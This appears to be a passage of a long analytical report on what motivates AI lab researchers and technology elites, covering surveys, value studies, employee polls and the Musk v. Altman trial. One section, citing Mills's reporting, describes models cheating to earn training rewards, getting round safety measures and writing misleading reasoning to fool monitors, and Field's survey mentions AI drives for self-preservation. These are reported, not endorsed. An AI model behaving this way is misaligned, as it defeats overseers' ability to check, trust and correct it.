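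Because people may exaggerate their generosity in surveys, James Andreoni and colleagues tested how they behaved instead. They delivered envelopes, some with visible cash inside, to the wrong addresses in a Dutch city to see who would send them on. Rich households returned more than poor ones did. Once they allowed for how much more the money and effort mattered to poor families, the researchers found no difference in how much the two groups cared about others.

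So there is little reason to assume that a researcher became less ethical when her shares rose. But these studies provide almost no evidence about fortunes of $100 million, and they compare rich people with poor people instead of following the same people as they grow rich. Money can also affect a decision without changing anyone's character. A researcher who would forfeit $5 million by resigning has a new reason to stay, even if she is as honest as before.

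### Distrust of AI companies

Few Americans trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. In a YouGov survey of 51,993 people aged 16 and over, conducted for Anthropic in November and December 2025, only 15% did, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic, 2026). By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three answers, and 44% included putting safety before growth.

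The survey predates the serious incidents of 2026, such as when one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian health data portal, so trust may have changed since. The other 85% includes people who answered "don't know" or skipped the question, so not all of them necessarily distrust the companies. Anthropic paid for the survey, but a company trying to flatter its industry would probably not have highlighted this result.

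The question was about who should make decisions, and people can oppose letting a company decide without thinking badly of its staff. Anthropic says that AI companies should not be the only ones to set AI's direction, so an employee who agrees could truthfully have answered that she doesn't trust AI companies with these decisions. Other respondents may doubt the companies' competence, or dislike private firms having so much power, whoever runs them.

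Few of the respondents have probably met a frontier researcher, either. Their distrust may be entirely reasonable, because they can see that a company has a financial incentive to sell AI faster without knowing what motivates its staff. But even if 95% of Americans thought lab researchers were greedy, that would be much better evidence of the companies' reputation than of the researchers' motives.

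### Working rules

An outsider can avoid some of these mistakes by asking how likely a piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a lab researcher is worried about AI, and that 90% of worried researchers would say so in public. Because worry is respectable at their lab, 60% of unworried researchers would also say they were worried. If she says she is worried, the chance that she means it rises only to 60%.

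Suppose there is a 50% chance that a researcher is worried about AI. Suppose also that 20% of worried researchers would give up most of their shares to warn the public, but only 2% of unworried ones would. If she does it, the chance that she is worried rises to 91%. If she doesn't, it falls only to 45%, because most worried researchers wouldn't do it either. These figures are invented, but they show why a costly act can be strong evidence of concern even though its absence is weak evidence of indifference.

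A few other habits help:

- Decide beforehand what would change your mind. People tend to take selfish acts at face value and look for a hidden motive behind generous ones, so a critic who has not named any evidence that would count in a lab's favour may never find any.
- Ask people what they did, when, and what else they considered, before asking why. They can report these things more reliably than causes, and others can often check them.
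- Give more weight to what someone believed before it paid to believe it, and to admissions that make them look bad. Even then, remember that some people exaggerate their selfishness to seem honest or worldly.
- Use the same standard for people you like. If an Anthropic researcher's shares make her judgement suspect, so do an OpenAI researcher's, and a critic with a book to sell has an incentive too.
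- Don't make safety depend on the verdict. A sincere person can build something catastrophic and a greedy one can follow a good law, so a regulator can require outside testing without knowing which of them runs the lab.

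## Whether technology founders and workers share distinctive values

Critics and admirers both write about people in technology as though they all held the same values. Social scientists can test this by asking people inside and outside the industry the same questions. They usually ask about values, meaning what a person considers important in general, such as equality, tradition or success. Values differ from motives for particular acts, since a founder who believes in equality may still have started a company to get rich. But if people in technology value much the same things as other educated people, their values do little to explain why they build AI and others don't.

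The main studies cover founders, billionaires and programmers, so they describe the groups AI labs recruit and raise money from more than the labs themselves.

### Founders who would tax the rich

*Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018) reports a February 2017 survey of people who had founded or run technology companies. (David Broockman is a political scientist, not OpenAI's Greg Brockman.) The researchers drew names at random from Crunchbase, a database of the industry, and contacted 4,245 people. They got 691 replies and analysed the 603 from American citizens and residents. The typical respondent was a millionaire running a company of about 100 people. For comparison, the researchers surveyed 1,152 campaign donors and 1,636 members of the public.

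Three-quarters of the founders had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9% Donald Trump. Most wanted higher taxes on incomes above $1 million (83%) and universal healthcare even if it raised taxes (82%). Only 24% said they would like to live in a society where government provides nothing except defence and police, compared with 44% of ordinary Democrats and 68% of Republican donors. Most of these founders therefore did not fit the libertarian stereotype.

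On regulation, the founders resembled Republican donors. Most (82%) thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted labour unions to lose influence, compared with 18% of Democratic donors.

| Position | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy for social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
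| Tax the wealthy but don't regulate tightly | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly but don't tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

*Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians* (Malhotra, 2023) gave a name to the founders' most common combination of views. It is less clear how peculiar that combination is to technology, because the researchers didn't survey the founders of restaurant chains or building firms, who may dislike rules about hiring and firing just as much. The millionaires in the table were only about 70 members of the public who said they had that much money. Two in five of the technology founders chose some other position. Amodei has asked for progressive taxation, which fits the profile, but also for binding laws on AI, which don't.

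### Florists and taxis

A founder who opposes regulation may simply be protecting profits. Ferenstein, writing for Brookings, addressed the suspicion that technology leaders are only "opportunistically liberal". To test it, the researchers asked half of each sample whether it was fair for Uber to charge more for rides when demand is high, a practice known as "surge pricing" that had made the taxi company unpopular. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to charge more for flowers on a holiday.

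Among founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was. The public was split over Uber, and most Democrats (61%) and Republicans (58%) thought the florists were being unfair. The technology industry has no stake in florists' prices, so the similarity of the founders' two answers suggests that they weren't just defending their industry when they called Uber's pricing fair.

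Founders didn't favour their own industry much elsewhere in the survey either. Their agreement that regulation does more harm than good rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale when the question specified regulation "of the technology industry" rather than "of business", while Democratic donors' agreement rose by 0.46 points. Nearly as many founders wanted to weaken public-sector unions (72%) as private-sector ones (76%), even though public-sector unions don't represent technology companies' employees.

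Founders might have picked up these opinions by running companies, so the researchers surveyed students at Stanford, which produces more technology founders than any other American university. They found that 57% of the computer science students would tax the wealthy without regulating business tightly, compared with 39% of the biology students. But the computer science students resembled other Democrats in their views on unions, so founders may develop their different view of unions later, through experience as employers.

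The answers to the florist question are evidence against the idea that founders judge each rule by its effect on technology profits. But the answers could still reflect an interest founders share with all employers, since they benefit from living in a country where businesses may set their own prices. They may also partly reflect the founders' education, since economics courses teach that higher prices bring out more drivers. Still, when the head of an AI company opposes a safety law, his motive could be a dislike of regulation he has held since college rather than greed. That would be no more reassuring, because he might oppose a good law too.

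### What billionaires say in public

Billionaires seldom answer surveys. For *A class for itself?*, Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021) approached the 100 richest people in technology on *Forbes* magazine's 2017 list and got one face-to-face interview, so they studied what these people had published instead. Thirty of the 100 had verified English-language Twitter accounts, and the researchers compared 49,790 of their tweets with the same number from random American users. They also analysed letters by the 17 who had signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of one's wealth, and the mission statements of 60 foundations.

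The researchers concluded from a computer count of words in tweets that the technology elite is "meritocratic". Their word list includes "merit", "deserve" and "earn", but also "great", "value" and "plus". The billionaires used such words in 4,633 tweets and the public in 2,267. But "great" was one of the two words the billionaires used most, and someone who tweets about a great quarter isn't claiming that talented people deserve to be rich. The billionaires also used about twice as many words as the public from a standard list about achievement. So they talk a lot about success, as one would expect of people who run companies, but the counts don't show whether they think successful people earned their success.

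The technologists are "missionary" in the sense that they say they want to make the world a better place. In his pledge letter, Zuckerberg writes of doing so for future generations. Other rich signatories made the same promise about as often, so the trait is shared by billionaires who give money away and isn't distinctive to technologists. The technologists' letters were more secular, using religious words half as often, and somewhat more cheerful.

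The evidence on democracy is weaker. In ordinary users' tweets, words about money and words about democracy appeared together slightly more often than chance would predict, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.01 in the billionaires' tweets. The researchers read this as the billionaires denying that money and democracy are connected, which is a lot to infer from such a small difference in word use.

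Publicists may have written many of the tweets and letters. Brockmann and colleagues reply that other rich people can afford publicists too, and that Giving Pledge signatories from outside technology tweeted differently from those within it. They add that a publicist presumably expresses the client's views. This argument may hold for views, but it is less helpful for motives, because publicists are paid to make their clients' motives look good.

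The researchers also trained software to guess whether a tweet came from a billionaire or an ordinary user, and it was right about 80% of the time. They took this as evidence that the technology elite is a "class for itself", Marx's phrase, which they use to mean a group with its own view of the world. Yet the topics and emotions they had set out to study explained only 5% of the difference between the two groups. The software could use any word, and the words typical of the billionaires included "airbnb", "tesla" and "salesforce", so it could have recognised some of them by mentions of their own companies, whatever their beliefs.

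### Ten basic values

Vocabulary and opinions on taxis are rather indirect evidence of what people care about. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, developed a more systematic approach. In his theory, people in all cultures recognise the same ten basic values but rank them differently. The values fall into four groups:

- Openness to change covers self-direction (thinking and choosing for oneself), stimulation and hedonism.
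- Self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Hedonism partly belongs here too.
- Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition.
- Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which is care for the people close to one, and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

Openness conflicts with conservation, so someone who ranks tradition first will usually rank novelty low. Self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence because it is hard to pursue power over people while giving their welfare equal weight.

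Schwartz also wrote 21 short statements to measure these values, and the European Social Survey (2023) includes them in every round. In *The high-tech elite?* (2025), Gilad Be'ery and Dmitry Epstein used the answers from 2012 to 2020 to compare software developers with other technology workers, with managers and professionals in other fields, and with the general population.

Developers put more weight on openness to change, individualism and universalism than all of these groups, and less on conservative values. Other technology workers, such as people in IT support or software testing, had much the same values as managers and professionals elsewhere, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *What Values Drive the Architects of Our Digital Future?* (2025).

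The findings on status are harder to interpret. Schwartz defines achievement as personal success that demonstrates competence by the standards of one's society, which is close to wanting to be thought clever. He defines power as status, prestige and control over people or resources, so this category mixes the prestige and dominance that Henrich and Gil-White separated. In an earlier conference paper, also called *The High-Tech Elite?*, Be'ery and Epstein (2023) reported that technology workers valued self-enhancement, which combines achievement with power, more than the general population did, and that developers valued it most. The abstract of the 2025 article doesn't mention self-enhancement and describes developers as individualists and universalists.

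The two descriptions are compatible, but they leave different impressions. A combined score also can't distinguish a developer who wants to do excellent work from one who wants to give orders. The conference paper therefore gives some evidence that status matters unusually much to programmers, but it calls its findings preliminary and doesn't show which kind of status they want.

It also found, perhaps more importantly for AI, that technology workers cared more than the general population about humanity at large but less about the people close to them. In other elite occupations, the two kinds of concern rose or fell together. Be'ery and Epstein connect this with a wish to improve the wider world rather than one's own community. Someone with these values might be especially attracted to a company that promises to benefit all of humanity, and might also underrate the harm it does to people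 nearby.

Demographics explain some of the differences. Technology workers in Europe are mostly young, educated men, and the differences shrank when the researchers took age, gender, education and income into account.

Even a real difference between groups reveals little about an individual. Suppose developers scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than other people on self-enhancement. If we picked one developer and one other person at random, the developer would have the higher score only 58% of the time.

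Nobody yet knows whether people with these values choose technology or acquire the values there. In *How Do Tech-Workers' Values and Politics Evolve?*, Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan have designed a study that follows Germans from before university into their working lives. The answer would matter to a lab that hopes its recruits will stay as conscientious as they were when hired.

### Workers and their bosses

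American technology workers are unusually left-wing. Niels Selling and Pontus Strimling compared them with employees in every other sector for a study published in 2023. Selling said in the Institute for Futures Studies' *Unique values among workers in tech* that only people in arts and entertainment were more liberal, and that employees in no other sector were as hostile to the establishment, for instance in rejecting the mainstream media and criticising the two-party system. These views came from the profession rather than the companies, so a programmer at a bank would presumably share them, but an accountant at Google might not.

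Technology companies' leaders were less conservative than leaders in most other industries. But their workers were so far to the left that the ideological gap between the two groups was the fourth largest of 18 sectors. Selling thinks this may help explain why technology companies have so many protests and whistleblowers.

Part of this outlook is specific to Americans rather than common to technology workers. In *Let that sink in*, Be'ery, Epstein and Sulitzeanu-Kenan used two international surveys to see whether it appears in other countries. Technology workers outside the United States were also liberal on cultural questions, but they did not share the Americans' economic preferences or distrust of the establishment. Developers again held more extreme opinions than other technology workers.

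For *A New Digital Divide?* (2025), Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in the San Francisco Bay Area in mid-2024. About 52% placed themselves on the left, 22% in the centre and 14% on the right. When asked how much the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influence their company's products, 81% answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". The survey had no comparison group, and employees may overestimate how much their boss's philosophy matters. But if the developers are right, a company's products may reflect its leader's values more than its staff's.

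The survey also shows that people can work on products that conflict with their values. At small startups, 38% of developers thought their own product was doing society more harm than good, compared with 11% at large firms. Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that startups may work on riskier ideas, or that people at large firms may be less willing to admit to harm.

### Did the leaders change their minds?

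The heads of Meta, Google and Apple stood near Trump at his inauguration in January 2025. Yet workers at all three companies had donated overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates in 2024, according to the Benton Institute's *Silicon Valley workers learn to worry about their politics*. Political Wire (2025), quoting *The Wall Street Journal*, put the Democrats' share of donations from the communications and electronics sector at about 80%. Fortune (2025) reported that Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, moved eight points toward Trump in 2024, but so did California as a whole.

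Donations from the very rich have moved much further toward Republicans. *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash* (Lake, 2026) reports that nearly 80 cents of every dollar American billionaires had given to the midterm elections by July 2026 went to Republicans. That figure includes billionaires outside technology. Musk had given $90 million by then and $446 million by the end of October, according to *The midterm billionaire war as America's oligarchs pick sides* (Mesa, 2026). Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was on the other side and funded groups that backed candidates who campaign against billionaires.

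Totals like these are a better measure of where the money goes than of how many donors support each party. If 1,000 founders each give $10,000 to Democrats and one gives $40 million to Republicans, Republicans receive 80% of the money even though 99.9% of the founders gave to Democrats.

Observers disagree about whether the leaders who did switch had a change of values or of interests. The case for interests is easier to make. Many startup investors and employees get paid when larger companies acquire their startups, and under President Biden the Federal Trade Commission challenged a series of these acquisitions. "Under Trump, there was a ton of liquidity," the investor Bradley Tusk, who planned to donate to Kamala Harris, told Fortune (2024). A few weeks before endorsing Trump, Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz wrote that they would support or oppose politicians based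 on what was good for startups, regardless of party or "their positions on other issues", as the Foundation for American Innovation recounts. Many more leaders endorsed nobody but were unhappy with Biden's regulators, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2024).

Others attribute the shift to values. Noahpinion's *Understanding the new Tech Right* lists seven causes, including taxes, antitrust and cryptocurrency but also resentment of left-wing activism and "cancel culture". Malhotra suspected in 2023 that technology leaders were moving right on Covid lockdowns, racial equity and free speech, but said he had no survey evidence. FlowingData (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* analysis of the 100 wealthiest Americans that cites both the leaders' "often-libertarian ideals" and their companies' economic interests.

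The 2017 survey suggests how technology leaders could switch parties without changing their policy views. Suppose a founder agrees with Democrats about taxes and social questions, which she gives a weight of 6, and with Republicans about regulation. In 2012 the parties hardly differ over technology, so she gives regulation a weight of only 2 and votes Democratic. By 2024 officials are blocking a merger that would have made her rich, so she gives regulation a weight of 8 and votes Republican.

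We could tell these explanations apart by asking leaders about issues in which they have no stake. In a 2017 survey, 67% of founders opposed the death penalty and 96% supported same-sex marriage. If those numbers have fallen sharply, values have changed. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey, so for now changed circumstances are the simplest explanation for most of the shift. It would be rash to say more about any one person.

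Some of the shift may also reflect turnover. A study of 97,469 American directors and executives, described in ProMarket, found a moderate move to the left, largely because new people had replaced old ones. Turnover can't fully explain the shift in technology, since Andreessen supported Clinton in 2016. But some of the donations may come from rich people who used to give little and now give a lot.

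### One elite or several?

A typical technology founder and an engineer at her company would probably agree about abortion, immigration and taxes on the rich, but they would be less likely to agree about whether it should be easier to fire workers. The opinions they share are the best evidence that founders and engineers form a single technology elite, but many lawyers and professors hold them too.

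Where the groups differ from other educated people, they differ in separate ways. Founders are unusual in supporting both redistribution and light regulation, while developers care unusually little for tradition and, in the United States, are unusually distrustful of authority. Values also vary by region, and an engineer in Texas may share few of them with one in Palo Alto. Short (2024), in *Political contributions by American inventors*, matched patents with campaign donations for 30,603 inventors and found that the Democrats' gains among them between 1980 and 2014 came from a few regions.

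"The technology elite" is therefore a reasonable name for people with great influence over technology, but they don't share values strongly enough to explain why some of them build AI that they think could kill everyone. Researchers at the labs may be more alike than this wider group, because the labs select them much more narrowly. There are also several surveys of AI researchers themselves.

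## What AI researchers say they believe and want

### An hour off the record

Before Jasmine Sun wrote about the "permanent underclass" for *The New York Times*, she interviewed friends, acquaintances and strangers who worked as researchers at the frontier labs. In hour-long, off-the-record conversations, she asked each of them about AI, its effect on the world and how hopeful they were. She described the project to Qureshi in June 2026.

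Sun asked AI researchers what they would tell a normal 17-year-old in America who gets Bs and doesn't think much about AI. Almost everyone had no idea. According to the 80,000 Hours transcript, they told her that it was a scary time and that they didn't expect many jobs to be left for that teenager. Libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics gave much the same answer.

Asking AI researchers what advice they would give a B student is useful because even those who have rehearsed a defence of their work have probably not rehearsed an answer to this question. The answers suggest that these researchers have noticed what AI could do to ordinary people's jobs. They don't show how much this bothers the researchers, since someone can predict harm without caring about the people it would affect.

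Sun also said it is not uncommon for lab researchers to think there is about a 10% chance that AI kills everybody. She probably wouldn't build a technology she thought was that dangerous, so she asked them why they did and whether it felt dissonant. The more common answer was that success would be worth the risk, because AI would end disease, make people immortal, and make goods so cheap that everyone could live on a basic income and spend their time with friends and family. Sun thinks this vision really does inspire them.

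The other answer, which disturbed her more, was that somebody would build powerful AI anyway. Sun described how this can lead a worried researcher at Anthropic to reason that the other labs would carry on without Anthropic, that she can at least help make AI safer, and that she might as well "get my bag", meaning her share of the money. We can't tell from this reasoning whether she would have stayed for the chance to make AI safer or for the money.

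Sun's interviews can't tell us how common each motive is. She summarised the conversations without naming anyone, so readers can't count the answers or go back to the speakers. People who are friends with a journalist may also be more reflective than their colleagues. And Sun seems to have asked about the harms before she asked about reasons. Someone who has just admitted that teenagers face a frightening future will want to justify herself, and might have talked more about curiosity or ambition if Sun had begun by asking what she enjoyed about her work. None of the reasons Sun listed was a wish to be admired, but few people would admit to that, even off the record. (The two remarks in favour of AI rule came from other conversations.)

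According to a friend of Sun's who studies AI at Berkeley, about half of the friend's doctoral cohort had decided to graduate early for jobs at AI labs, and had chosen dissertation topics that would help them get in. Sun took this as a sign of how badly people want a stake in AI. But a student who expects AI to overtake her research within three years would also hurry to graduate, even if the labs paid no more than a university.

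### What Anthropic's employees expect

Anthropic polled its own staff for *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compares their predictions with those of American adults. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026), 1,334 employees, about a quarter of the company, took part in August 2026, and the polling firm Morning Consult put mostly the same questions to 10,980 adults. The employees all work at a frontier lab, but they come from every department and include people who have never trained a model.

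| | Anthropic staff | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | More than half | 5% of workers |
| Average share of their own working time they expect AI to be able to cover by 2030 | 75% | 28% of workers' time |
| Say AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

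The comparison is a little uneven because adults could answer "don't know", while employees could only skip the question. The results exclude the 12% to 21% of adults who chose "don't know" on any given question.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues infer that the groups have similar theories of the economy but different experience of AI. Selection could also explain the gap between the groups, because people who already expected rapid progress had more reason to apply to Anthropic. The company could test the two explanations by surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later.

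Almost all the employees who replied think very powerful AI is close. That belief is part of the ideology critics describe, but nobody asked them whether building such AI is good, or whether Anthropic should build it. The same prediction could come from an optimist who wants cures, a fatalist who sees no way to stop AI development, or someone who wants shares before she loses her salary.

The poll makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. Employees expect much more automation than the public does and, like the public, link automation to unemployment, so they presumably expect more people to lose their jobs.

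### Fears about models the labs have not released

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to them, many employees no longer believe that the labs can safely release their strongest models. Some think researchers will find a solution, while others want the companies to stop training new models. A proposal between these positions is to keep the strongest models for use only inside the labs, where they could work on science or mathematics.

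The sources gave technical reasons. The labs train models by rewarding them for passing tests. As models improve, they get better at cheating to earn the reward, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. The most advanced models now show less of that reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version of it. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than their makers "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

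Two dozen people would be less than 0.5% of Anthropic's staff, and not all of Mills's sources work at the labs. People who contact a reporter are also likely to be more worried than those who don't. Mills therefore shows what each side of the debate thinks, but not how many employees are on each side. The signatures of 1,171 lab employees on *Pacing the Frontier* are stronger evidence that concern is widespread, although someone can support limits on AI and still think the current models are fit to release.

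Employees told Mills that they fear executives will choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks are. The employees know these executives better than outsiders do, but they are still guessing at the executives' motives, and people tend to overestimate how much money motivates others. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company may hold back even if doing so hurts it.

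A few lab researchers have made similar statements under their own names. In September, Jacob Coxon wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Fortune (2026) quoted another researcher, Marks, as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought the companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

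If Marks is right that senior employees are the most worried about AI, that counts against the simplest account of self-deception. Senior employees usually own the most shares, so they have the most to gain from persuading themselves that AI is safe. They may be worried because they have seen the evidence. But at Anthropic, many senior people are also early hires, who came from a community that was already afraid of AI. A survey could separate the two explanations by comparing senior and junior staff who joined in the same year.

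*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) describes a report commissioned by the US government that found significant concern about safety among workers at leading labs. One of the report's co-authors said the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". The companies' leaders did not ask for limits until more than two years later, so the employees were not simply repeating what their bosses had said.

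### Researchers in the wider field

Most surveys of AI researchers invite people who have published at large conferences, regardless of where they work. The results therefore describe the field that the labs recruit from better than they describe the labs themselves.

Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Field didn't record whether any of them worked at a frontier lab, and the industry averages are consistent with a group of only 14 people.

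Field found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. The 77% therefore includes people who consider the danger exaggerated but think researchers should pay it some attention, so it doesn't measure how many researchers are frightened.

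Respondents tended either to see AI as a tool that people can always switch off or to expect advanced AI to develop drives of its own, such as a drive to preserve itself. Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the arguments. For example, 63% knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, including their own survival.

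The evidence for that explanation is weak. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation. Even that may partly reflect the fact that people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. When Field asked participants to read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology, their opinions hardly changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the theory that sceptics would be persuaded if they heard the case.

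Among these respondents, disbelief in the danger is probably a more common reason for carrying on than indifference. In Field's survey, 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many of them may have changed their minds since, as Mills reports that an unreleased version of Claude has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

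In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked more directly what developers should do, though only about AI that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. In May 2024 they surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and 825 American adults.

| | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 68% | 85% |
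| Developers should never choose to build AI with experiences | 17% | 41% |
| Governments should regulate such AI now | 41% | 66% |

Researchers accepted that developers have duties but were less willing than the public to rule anything out. They were evenly split on immediate regulation, with 40% opposed. Like the technology founders who supported high taxes but disliked rules for business, many seem to want developers to behave well without the government making them. The statement about safeguards was also easy to agree with because it didn't specify which risks the safeguards were for.

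The same survey offers some evidence against the idea that successionism is common among AI researchers. Only 35% of researchers thought an AI with experiences should have rights to things such as energy and maintenance, compared with 49% of the public. If many researchers wanted machines to inherit the world, we would expect them to support these rights more than the public does. A few powerful successionists could still exist without changing the average much.

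Experts are more hopeful about AI than the public, but many distrust the companies building it. Wiblin, summarising an interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, describes a "night and day" gap between a worried public and optimistic insiders. eMarketer reports that 69% of experts thought AI would help the economy, compared with 21% of American adults. But 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would build and use AI responsibly, compared with 59% of the public.

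In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine learning researchers, chosen for their conference papers rather than their employers. A strong majority already wanted the field to give AI safety research a higher priority. Few of them had a chatbot to sell then, three years before ChatGPT, so marketing can't easily explain their answer.

General support for safety doesn't show what people would give up for it. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues came closer to measuring this in 2022, when they asked Americans to weigh values such as safety, privacy and fairness in AI systems. The 175 practitioners in the study considered these values less important than the public did, and ranked them differently. They worked on many kinds of AI, so the result is weak evidence about frontier labs today. They also may not care less about these values, but rate each one lower because they know that more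 privacy, for example, can mean less accuracy.

### Indifference and ideology in the answers

These sources make one form of indifference unlikely at the labs. Researchers who were too absorbed in their work to think about its effects would not have such gloomy expectations for a 17-year-old, or argue about whether to stop training models. Researchers who have thought about the consequences and don't care are much harder to identify in a survey, because they can say they are worried without hurting their standing at a lab where worry is respectable.

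The evidence for ideology is better, and comes from comparing the labs with the rest of the field. In Field's survey, only 27% thought that existing methods could produce AGI. At Anthropic, 91% expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The questions differ, and AI improved a great deal between the two surveys, so the true gap is smaller than the difference between those numbers. Still, if lab employees expect powerful AI much sooner than equally skilled researchers elsewhere, then probably either belief influences who joins or the labs influence what their employees believe. Belief helps to explain why people build AI in the first case, but in the second it may only help them feel better about a job they took for other reasons.

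### Why the surveys leave out money and status

Almost none of this research measures whether people build AI for money or admiration, mainly because the studies were about other subjects. Sacher and colleagues studied the economy, Field studied disagreement about risk, and Dreksler and colleagues studied machine consciousness. The lack of evidence for these motives therefore doesn't show that they are weak.

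Asking researchers directly about their motives wouldn't help much. Few people will say in a survey that they joined a lab to be thought clever, and some who did join for that reason don't know it. Only the companies can reach all of their staff, and they have little to gain from publishing a finding that many of their researchers came for the shares. Outsiders have to rely on whoever replies. Anonymity is also difficult in such a small profession, where a job title and a starting date may be enough to identify someone.

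But economists and sociologists have ways around some of these problems. For example, Sauermann and Roach estimated how much doctoral students would give up to be able to publish, without asking whether vanity motivated them.

### A survey that would measure them

A better study would apply the removal test to hundreds of people. A university would run it at several labs and also invite people who had left a lab or turned down a job at one, because current staff can't explain why others stayed away. Each participant would see pairs of imaginary job offers, with features varied at random, and choose one offer from each pair.

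| Feature of the offer | Motive that a large effect would point to |
|---|---|
| Salary and shares | Money |
| Whether colleagues you admire will know which results were yours | Intellectual prestige |
| A say in when the lab releases a model | Power |
| The lab's record on safety | Concern for others |
| Whether a less careful lab will do the work if you don't | Belief in "better us than them" |

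Because the features vary independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one and compare it with the effect of pay. Suppose credit from colleagues makes people 9 percentage points more likely to choose an offer, and an extra $500,000 a year makes them 6 points more likely. Credit would then be worth roughly $750,000 a year to a typical participant. A good reputation also leads to better-paid jobs, so the offers should state that nobody outside the lab will learn who did what.

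The study could use a list experiment to measure motives that people won't admit to. Half of the participants see four harmless statements, such as "I moved to a new city for this job", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I would leave if my shares became worthless." If the first group's average is 2.10 and the second's is 2.45, about 35% of the second group agreed with the fifth statement, and nobody can tell which of them did.

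This secrecy makes the estimate less precise. With 300 people in each half and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 6,000 participants, more than Anthropic employs. The method could distinguish a lab where almost nobody would leave from one where half would, but it couldn't detect much smaller differences.

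People give up nothing when they make an imaginary choice, so participants should also make at least one real choice. Small payments would mean little to people with millions in shares, but most of them are short of time. The researchers running the study could ask everyone to spend two hours checking an account of a safety failure, and tell a random half that their colleagues will see a list of those who helped. People who volunteer without the list probably care about the problem or enjoy solving it. If many more volunteer with the list, reputation matters too.

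With participants' permission, the researchers could check a year later who had left, moved to safety work or sold their shares. If the people who said they cared most about safety made the same choices as everyone else, their answers would deserve much less weight.

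## Whether the leaders' private words match their public ones

Nobody has surveyed the heads of the labs about their motives, but a lawsuit has exposed some of what they wrote when they didn't expect the public to read it. In *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, lawyers produced years of emails, text messages and call notes. They also produced the journal that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept while the founders argued over the company's future.

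### The dispute and the verdict

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018, the year before it opened its for-profit arm. In his lawsuit, he accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, with Microsoft's help. He asked the court to remove both men, undo the restructuring and send up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, with nothing for himself. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk knew this, and that he sued because he couldn't control the company.

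Musk's complaint had contained 26 claims. Just before the trial, he cut the case to breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, Fortune (2026) reported. He dropped his fraud claims, so the jury would not have ruled on fraud even if it had reached the substance of the case.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late. He had three years to bring the first and two years to bring the second, and he sued on 5 August 2024, so the cut-off dates were in August 2021 and August 2022, according to Local News Matters. Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors had to skip the rest of the form because they answered yes to both questions about timing. They therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had broken a trust, or whether Musk's own conduct should count against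 him. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

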